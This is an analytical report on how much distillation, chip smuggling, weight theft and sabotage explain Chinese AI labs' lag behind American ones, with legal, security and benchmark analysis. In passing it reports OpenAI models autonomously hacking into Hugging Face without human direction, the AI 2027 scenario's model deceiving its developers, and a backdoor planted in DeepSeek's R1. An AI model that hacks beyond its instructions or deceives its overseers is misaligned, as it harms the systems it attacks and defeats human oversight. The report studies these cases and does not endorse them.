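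The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets anyone build on it, so training on its outputs is hardly malicious. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reports that K3 appeared about a month after the US government had Fable withdrawn. Unless Moonshot had used Fable for many months by then, the data could have affected only the last stage of K3's training, which could still have improved the model but would not explain most of its ability.

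### How China and the accused companies replied

The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo. DeepSeek had already addressed part of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, which contain some AI-written text. The denial covers only OpenAI's models and the original R1, so it does not conflict with Anthropic's findings about later use of Claude.

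In July 2026, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build Kimi K3. Beijing insisted that Chinese companies had made their progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some researchers outside government also objected, citing the lack of evidence and technical innovations in the model.

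China's commerce ministry responded to the joint advisory on 9 September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies have disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The spokesperson also warned that China "will surely take resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese AI companies on this pretext. The ministry did not specify the countermeasures, and it offered to discuss AI in the talks that the two presidents had agreed to hold.

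The ministry is right that distillation is common, but its reply does not address the allegation that Chinese companies used false accounts to buy a service the seller had refused them. The agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, so the two governments disagree mainly about the deception.

### Why the law is unsettled

Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, describes Anthropic's accusation as part of a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The easiest claim is breach of contract, because the leading American providers' terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic's also exclude customers in China. But breach of contract is usually not a crime. A developer that bought access through a reseller may argue that it never agreed to the terms, and an American company would struggle to collect damages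 in China.

Trade-secret law could be more powerful, but it is hard to apply to a model's answers. A company cannot easily call an answer secret after sending it to a customer, and US law allows people to work out a product's secrets by studying it. The same law forbids obtaining secrets by misrepresentation, which might cover false accounts. In 2020 a federal appeals court considered a comparable case, in which a company had used an automated program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that taking so many might be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. A provider's claim would probably be strongest where someone had tricked a model into revealing reasoning that the provider tries to hide.

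Copyright offers providers even less protection. American law protects only works with a human author, and OpenAI and Anthropic give their customers whatever rights exist in the outputs. A copyright claim would also be awkward for the companies, because they trained their own models on other people's books and websites without asking. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies was not. The company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

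Western developers also train on other companies' outputs. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University built a model called Alpaca from answers written by an OpenAI model. They released it for non-commercial use only, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using the answers to develop competing models. Since 2025 much of this training has lawfully used Chinese models. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, so Nvidia could train some of its Nemotron models on R1's answers without deceiving anyone. Chinese developers cannot get permission to train on Claude's answers on any terms.

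### Countermeasures and their effect

Providers have acted faster than legislators. By February, Anthropic had built tools to detect coordinated accounts, begun checking educational, research and start-up accounts more strictly, and was sharing technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), it added further safeguards in October after reporting more distillation attempts. One stops users from changing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract.

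The joint advisory recommends a less visible defence, slightly altering answers when the provider suspects distillation. The idea resembles the sabotage that Gus Weiss proposed against the KGB in 1982. Altered answers could also produce better evidence. If a provider planted a distinctive error and later found it in a Chinese model, it could link its logs to that model's training. The danger is that customers the provider wrongly suspects would also receive bad answers.

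The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to assess distillation campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). Members introduced it in the House on 15 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass the bill in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the Washington think tank IAPS argues that the White House should also address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

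By mid-October, according to Zhou, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, for distillation. Z.AI was already on the list because the Commerce Department had accused it in January 2025 of helping China's military modernisation. The listing restricts American companies' exports to Z.AI, but if the agencies are right, the company still obtained billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

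The first sign that the safeguards work came in late November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said new US limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027.

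If this is true, it suggests that Z.AI had been relying to some extent on American models' answers, because a company that did not need them would lose no time when they became harder to get. But the claim comes from one anonymous person, who said this was only part of the reason for the delay, and large models often run late for other reasons. That same week, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says can match models three or four times its size because of a new design. The safeguards may have slowed Z.AI's largest project, but they had not stopped it from releasing new models.

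## Incident reports, security assessments and scenarios: theft of model weights and sabotage

Buying a stronger model's answers transfers some of its ability, but a thief who copied its weights would have all of it. As of early December 2026, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing the weights of a leading closed model. But weights have leaked without a break-in from two companies that had given copies to outsiders. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models.

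### What intruders have taken from AI companies

The known breaches mostly exposed documents and code, or let outsiders use a model without permission. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI staff discussed their technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

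Publicly known Chinese attempts are rarer than the level of concern might suggest. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, cites SweetSpecter, a group that has targeted OpenAI's staff with deceptive emails since at least 2024. OpenAI suspected that the group was based in China and said the emails had not succeeded.

In late March 2026, researchers found nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's unpublished files open to anyone on the internet, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. At about the same time, the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. Lohn told the congressional commission that Chinese readers would have noticed the part of that code that Anthropic used to spoil the training of models that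 copied its product.

In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, which was not on general release. They had access to Mythos for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out and said the contractors had not accessed any weights or customer data, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is.

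Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to access a pre-release Claude model. The report also describes suspected Russian state hackers who stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built.

In September three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that they were testing OpenAI's security and reached private code.

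The most serious allegation against an insider at a leading AI developer involves Saudi Arabia. In October, US prosecutors accused a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room (ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, 2026). They say he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and infant son (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). They also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). It was not immediately clear what the device had recorded, if anything (Al-Monitor, *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office*, 2026). No court has yet tested the prosecutors' claims. If they are true,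 Saudi Arabia, a country friendly with the United States, had better access to OpenAI's meetings than any Chinese spy is publicly known to have had.

### Whether a theft could have gone unnoticed

The lack of a confirmed theft is fairly weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and Google took more than 18 months to notice Linwei Ding's first uploads. A company that discovered a theft might keep quiet to protect its reputation, and a foreign intelligence service would have no reason to announce one.

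Mahmood repeats a 2025 report that people inside American AI companies believe foreign states regularly steal leading models' weights. These insiders may know about incidents their employers have hidden, or they may be inferring theft from poor security. Mahmood is also careless about at least one case, writing in the brief that Ding collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers, which Ding's trial did not show.

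The distillation campaigns are evidence against widespread theft of model weights. A developer that had Claude's weights could produce as many answers as its chips allowed and see the reasoning and token probabilities that Anthropic withholds from customers, so it would have little reason to buy answers through thousands of false accounts. The accused companies therefore probably did not have the current weights in early 2026, though the Chinese government could have had a copy that it did not share with them.

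### RAND's five security levels

Analysts often judge AI companies' defences using the scale in the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). A company reaches a level if it can probably stop attackers at that level and below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough effort behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
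| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Levels 4 and 5 differ mostly in how determined a state is to steal the weights. A company at level 3 could lose them even to a state making only an ordinary effort.

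People who spoke to the Financial Times for a report published on 4 December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises that report, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

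That is a fair objection to the exact rating, but Anthropic has conceded the main point. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic said its security measures protected weights against non-state threats. In its August 2026 risk report, it said those measures still did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers, and that no leading developer could stop them. These statements are better evidence than the leaked ratings, because a company has little to gain from admitting such a weakness.

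AI may also be making the levels harder to maintain. RAND defined them by the people and money behind an attack, and AI can do some of those people's work. In April 2026 Lohn thought this danger was still more hypothetical than real, and that it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. By September Anthropic was reporting that lone operators had sustained campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The Hacktron researchers used Claude in their break-in. *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face without human direction.

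Better security costs an AI company money and slows its research, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. In Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026), Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute says that AI companies lack the security and oversight one would expect of defence contractors, and that some may not want it.

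*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible security improvements with help from more than 20 experts and officials. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI scored highest for importance. The paper discloses that several members of the research team work for security firms that could profit from some of the recommendations, though a deterrence strategy is mainly a task for governments.

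### What stolen weights would supply

A thief with the weights could use the model at once without the owner's safeguards, and the owner could not cut off access. The thief could also train the model further, adapt it to the Chinese language or to military work, and use its outputs to train smaller models.

Stolen weights might be more useful to a state than to a company. A Chinese company that sold a copy of Claude under its own name would risk exposure and sanctions, whereas an intelligence service could use the model in secret. Lohn says that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that leading models now offer an advantage in cyber operations. Because Anthropic did not offer Mythos to the public, a foreign government could learn what the model could do only by stealing it. Anthropic's list of thousands of unfixed software flaws was another attractive target.

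Running one copy would not take many chips. A model with 3 trillion parameters, the reported size of Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5, takes up about 3 terabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 38 of them could hold the model, though its working data would need a few more. At 38 chips per copy, 100,000 H100s could hold about 2,600 copies. A rival with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies, which matters if the aim is to automate research or serve millions of customers. China's many H20s are fairly well suited to running copies of a model.

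Stolen weights would come without the training data or a record of failed experiments, so their benefit would fade as the leader developed newer models. But theft becomes more attractive than the alternatives as customer checks and distillation defences improve. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's risk report makes this argument.

According to Lohn, theft could become more valuable because companies are recording more of their working knowledge for AI agents to use. Engineers might once have kept their reasons for abandoning a method in their heads, but an agent can use them only if they are written down. A thief who took such files along with the weights could get some of the know-how for building the next model.

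### The 2015 pledge as evidence of restraint

Obama and Xi tried to limit this kind of theft in September 2015 by promising not to hack for commercial secrets. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that successful intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years.

The pledge cannot explain the whole fall in Chinese hacking, because FireEye's figures started to drop in mid-2014, more than a year before the two leaders met. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which may have stopped military hackers from stealing for private clients. American officials were openly considering sanctions in the weeks before the meeting, and that threat may have reduced the hacking more than the pledge did.

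The fall may have been smaller than it appeared, because FireEye could count only what it detected, and China was moving work from military units to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were generally harder to catch. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts to hack seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the agreement, starting the day after it was made.

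The restraint did not last, and by 2018 US officials were saying publicly that China had broken its promise. That December the Justice Department charged two men with hacking technology companies around the world for the Ministry of State Security. China's foreign ministry called the accusations fabricated. Neither government formally withdrew from the agreement, but by then it had little effect.

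These events suggest that Beijing can reduce hacking when it wants to, at least for a while. But the Stasi's records suggest that a few items can account for most of the benefit of espionage, so a 90 per cent fall in intrusions would do little to protect model weights if one of the remaining intrusions reached a server that held them. The pledge also covered only theft for commercial advantage, so a government that stole a model for its military or intelligence service could claim that it had kept its word.

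### American operations against Chinese firms

The United States has relied on the same distinction. In March 2014 *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported on a National Security Agency operation against Huawei, based on documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. The agency had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, copied the source code of some products and read executives' emails. It wanted to find out whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military, and to use the company's equipment to spy on other countries that bought it.

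The agency replied that it does not steal trade secrets for American companies, and the published documents contain no sign that it gave Huawei's code to a competitor. Even so, American spies took the same kind of material that the United States accuses China of taking, and the difference in motive may not have mattered much to Huawei.

In 2023 China's Ministry of State Security said the United States had been breaking into Huawei's servers since 2009. In December 2024 China's national cyber emergency centre accused a US intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from a large technology company and a materials research institute. The centre named neither victim and published little that outsiders could check. The Snowden documents are stronger evidence than these accusations because the NSA wrote them.

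The evidence of attacks on Chinese AI companies is even thinner. DeepSeek restricted new registrations in January 2025 because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks, and Chinese researchers traced some of the traffic to American internet addresses. Attackers routinely use computers in other countries, so the addresses are weak evidence of who was responsible. American spies have less reason to steal Chinese weights, since Chinese developers release the weights of many of their best models for free.

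### The theft in "AI 2027"

Nobody has documented a major theft of model weights, so forecasters have imagined one. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the story, China concentrates much of its compute in one secure zone but stays behind. In early 2027 it steals the weights of Agent-2, a model that already does much of OpenBrain's research.

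The US president responds by authorising cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage. OpenBrain soon builds better models, but China remains only a few months behind. When OpenBrain's staff later find signs that their newest model is deceiving them, the small lead becomes an argument against slowing down.

The story is consistent with the theory of copying, since the theft does not put China ahead and DeepCent lacks the chips to make full use of the copy. The theft still matters because the stolen model can do AI research. If models could not speed up research much, the same theft would give China little more than a useful product for several months.

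The story may overstate how much China's leaders care about the race. A government that wanted above all to have the strongest model would hardly tolerate the chip shortages that Lohn describes. But Chinese policy could change quickly, particularly if officials believed that an American company was close to automating research.

The story also depends on many events happening in sequence. A path of five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of following from the last, has about a 17 per cent chance of happening. Readers tend to find such a story more convincing as it gains detail, although each added detail makes it less likely. But weights could be stolen in many ways that the story does not mention. Three independent paths, each with a 17 per cent chance, would give about a 42 per cent chance of at least one theft. These numbers are only illustrative. *AI 2027* helps readers see how a theft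 could affect later decisions, but no scenario is evidence of how likely a theft is.

### Sabotage as a way to slow the leader

A trailing country can also narrow the gap by slowing the leader down. Mahmood expects Chinese agents to try to corrupt American models and thinks they will succeed, but his brief gives no example of this. Its clearest example is of a Western researcher who, working alone in 2025, planted a hidden weakness in DeepSeek's Chinese model R1 at almost no cost.

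In the best-known case of sabotage inside an AI company, ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for deliberately interfering with the training of a model, and later sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). The company said its commercial models were unaffected. The case had nothing to do with espionage, and it shows that an insider can do damage without a state's help.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominance in AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They reason that a country with far superior AI could overpower the others, or could lose control of its system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival. They could spy on the project and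 disrupt it, first covertly and then, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try for dominance. The three call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

One important weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons is that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone would notice, whereas here a state would have to strike first, based on an intelligence judgement about how close its rival was. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and policy analyst, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states could not see a rival's progress clearly enough or agree on what should trigger an attack. A state that misjudged its rival's progress could start a war over a project that posed no immediate danger, or act too late to stop a dangerous one.

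Sabotage might also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009. Iran replaced them, and estimates of the delay to its nuclear program range from almost nothing to about two years. An AI company with copies of its model in several places might recover faster, unless the attacker destroyed chips that were hard to replace.

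The earlier model of theft can also be used to estimate roughly how much a delay helps the follower. Suppose the follower is 8 months behind, advances at 0.8 of the leader's normal pace, and stops the leader's work for 2 months. In that time the follower makes 1.6 months of progress, which reduces the gap to 6.4 months. Once the leader resumes, the gap takes 8 months to return to its original size. In the same example, a theft reduced the gap to 4 months, and its benefit lasted 20 months. Unlike copying alone, sabotage could put the follower ahead, but only if it stopped the leader for more than 10 months.

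A follower that depends on the leader's models has less to gain from sabotage. If Chinese developers get useful training data from Claude and GPT, stopping work on those models would also slow their own progress. Sabotage makes more sense for a country that no longer expects to catch up, or that fears what the leader will do with its next model.

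## Capability measurements: how much of the AI gap these methods explain

Most broad comparisons in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. That lag reflects everything Chinese developers have done, openly or covertly. Smuggled chips and distillation probably shortened it, perhaps by several months, but nobody can observe how Chinese models would have performed without them.

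### How far behind Chinese models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single underlying ability and each test a difficulty, and estimates the values that best predict all the scores. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 months.

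CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, uses a similar method. It calculates the chance that a model with ability θ completes a task of difficulty δ as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, V4 scored 800 and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of success, so on a task that V4 completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's paper reports a lag of three to six months.

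In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the gap look much smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But the blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind overall, and scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for it, between those of two American models from earlier in the year.

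NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that two open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were level with closed models from four to seven months earlier.

| Who measured it | Chinese model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best at each date since 2023 | 7 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 to 6 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
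| scaling01, from the ECI | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, from the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| thezvi | Kimi K3 | At least 4, probably 6 |

The K3 figures are for July 2026, when the model came out. A lag measured on release day grows by a month every month until the follower releases something better. A developer that is 5 months behind on release day and releases a major model every 6 months will be 11 months behind just before its next release, and 8 months behind on average. Other Chinese developers may release better models in between, so the national lag grows less than this.

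### Why the answer depends on the test

Chinese models come closest on well-known public tests. CAISI's results for V4 show how much the gap can vary.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, unpublished set) | 79% | 46% |
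| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 78% | 44% |
| Computer security challenges | 71% | 32% |

Both models score near 100 per cent in mathematics, so that test can hardly distinguish them. Developers can train for public tests, or on data that happens to contain the questions, but this is harder with unpublished tests. As an American agency, CAISI has an interest in the result, but it chose its tests before seeing any scores and reproduced DeepSeek's own figure for GPQA.

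Moonshot's choice of tests similarly flattered K3. Of the 35 it published, 24 measured vision or work as an agent, and none was a security test or, in scaling01's view, a serious mathematics test. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent work and short programming problems, which helps explain why it shows such a small lag.

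K3's weakest known area is computer security. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

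Some reports express the gap as a percentage, which can make months of work sound tiny even when the figure is accurate. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3 per cent, and Caixin Global (2026) cites a Stanford figure of 2.7 per cent. On the ECI, K3's score of 155.5 is about 3 per cent below Fable 5's 160. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 4.5-point difference represents nearly four months of progress.

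A month of lag may also represent more progress than it used to. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open models, most of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months.

### What unreleased American models hide

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If the leader uses its models internally for h_L months before releasing them, and the follower for h_F months, the gap between their best internal models is

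internal lag = public lag + h_L − h_F

If the public lag is 5 months, and the leader holds its models for 3 months before release and the follower for 1, the internal lag is 7 months. Scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month.

A model that never goes on general release is even easier to miss. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was in limited use from April 2026, and scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161. K3 scored well below that three months later, but Mythos did not affect K3's backward-looking lag because other American models had already passed K3's level. In scaling01's view, K3 seemed to have caught up mostly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models. According to Epoch AI, Tang Jie of Z.AI has also suggested that the gap may actually be widening.

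### The attribution problem

The contribution of grey-zone methods is the lag that Chinese developers would have had without them minus the lag that analysts measure. Analysts can estimate the measured lag fairly well, but if it is 5 months, the lag without grey-zone methods could have been 6 months or 18.

tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The US-derived part includes smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. It also includes lawful help, such as returning researchers and practice tasks bought for reinforcement learning, so it is larger than the contribution of grey-zone methods.

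Other explanations could account for much of the progress. Chinese companies have made real advances of their own. V4 handles very long texts with a fraction of the computing power its predecessor needed, which Chris McGuire of CFR, who wants tighter chip controls, calls a real engineering achievement. In *America First*, mtslive notes that techniques from Chinese laboratories have become central to American models. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center attributes K3's success largely to talent, infrastructure and resources, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

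Followers can also learn a lot from published work, or from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that nearly reproduced Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Chinese companies can also learn from one another because they release so many models openly. They have also bought chips lawfully and rented many more abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026.

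Trailing the leader by a few months is also normal among American companies. In August 2025 Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 143.8 on the ECI, between OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025. That put Anthropic four to eight months behind, yet less than a year later it was one of the two leaders. A lag of several months is therefore not by itself a sign of copying. But the margins of error are wide, and Anthropic had far more compute than its Chinese rivals, so the comparison doesn't show that those rivals could have kept up without covert help.

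### Which methods favour the follower

Epoch AI proposes that an advantage narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Suppose the leader has ten times as much compute as the follower. A technique that doubles the value of compute leaves the ratio at ten to one if both sides learn it, but reduces it to five to one if only the follower does.

New ideas do not clearly pass this test. A shortage of chips pushes Chinese developers to be efficient, but leading American companies can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Some inventions are also more valuable to companies with more compute.

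Copying ideas helps both sides, because American companies read Chinese papers and study Chinese models. A developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Recruitment seems to favour the United States, since most leading Chinese researchers who work there stay.

Distillation helps followers more than leaders, according to Epoch AI, because a weaker model's developer has more to gain from a stronger model's answers. Chip smuggling does so more clearly, since every smuggled chip adds to the follower's compute and gives American developers nothing. Stolen weights would also help followers more, but no theft has been confirmed, so there is no effect to estimate.

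### Converting the advantages into months

A rough calculation can convert these advantages into time. Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by the gains from better methods. If it grows by a factor of G each year at the frontier, and a grey-zone method multiplies the follower's effective compute by k, the method is worth

m = 12 · ln k / ln G

months. The rate of growth is uncertain, so the table uses three values of G, with tenfold growth as the middle case.

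| Advantage | k | G = 5 | G = 10 | G = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, counting rented compute | 1.30 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Smuggled chips, compute inside China only | 1.55 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Smuggled chips plus half of Huawei's, if TSMC made them | 2.19 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Distillation that cuts only the cost of final training | 1.23 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Distillation that makes all compute go three times as far | 3.00 | 8.2 | 5.7 | 3.9 |

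The smuggling rows use the median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents. With the low and high ends of the estimated range, the second row would show 1.1 and 4.4 months at tenfold growth. The 1.23 for distillation is based on the assumptions that final training takes a quarter of a developer's budget and that distillation cuts the cost of that training by three-quarters.

At tenfold growth, smuggled chips were worth 2.3 months of progress and distillation 5.7, for a total of 8 months. Without either, K3 would have been about 13 months behind instead of about 5. On the ECI, 8 months of progress is about 9 points, so K3 would have scored about 146, close to Moonshot's own Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. The lowest estimates for the two methods add up to only about 2.4 months, in which case K3 would have been 7 to 8 months behind without them.

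This calculation's biggest weakness is its assumption that Chinese companies would have done nothing else to make up for the loss. They could have replaced smuggled chips by renting more chips abroad or using more of Huawei's, and they could have learned from another model instead of Claude. Any such substitute makes the true contribution of these methods smaller than calculated.

The calculation also uses national totals, but individual companies build the models. One developer's gain could range from nothing to far more than 2.3 months, depending on its share of the smuggled chips. Chips that arrived in late 2025 also could not have helped train a model released that summer.

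Compute is also a poor predictor of a single model's ability. Epoch AI's data suggest that xAI used nearly 90 times as much compute to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, yet the two models had almost the same ECI score. A threefold saving in compute could therefore help a skilled developer much more than a wasteful one.

The calculation could also understate the effect. A company that fell a year behind might lose customers, investors and researchers, and then fall further behind.

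### Evidence that could separate the explanations

If Chinese developers depend heavily on grey-zone methods, restricting those methods should slow them down, and there are early signs that it has. OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil in 2026, and an anonymous source cited by The Business Times partly blamed these safeguards for the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites someone familiar with Moonshot who said the safeguards had slowed its work too, and that it had started distilling models from Google and Meta. Moonshot evidently valued the models' answers enough to look for a new source. But if Google's and Meta's models are nearly as good for distillation, losing access to Claude and GPT would set it back little.

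Compute may matter more to Moonshot. The Business Times, citing anonymous sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its compute abroad. That would push Kimi K4 to around mid-2027. By the earlier arithmetic, a release-day lag of 5 months would grow to 17 months before the next model came out. Much of the compute at risk was lawful to rent, so a delay to K4 would partly reflect Moonshot's need for foreign chips and only partly its use of covert methods.

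Earlier chip restrictions did not clearly widen the gap. According to The Decoder, the UK AISI estimated that open models trailed by six to ten months at the start of 2025 and later by four to seven months. The United States restricted sales of the H20 during that period. Chinese developers may have compensated by smuggling or renting chips, distilling other models, or improving their methods, and the shorter lag is consistent with any of these.

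The timing of Chinese progress is also weak evidence of how much distillation contributed. Scaling01 looked for a sudden acceleration that might mark the start of large-scale distillation, and found that Chinese companies had progressed faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. But US agencies say the distillation began by late 2024, and scaling01 also suggests that Chinese developers may simply have been training for that index.

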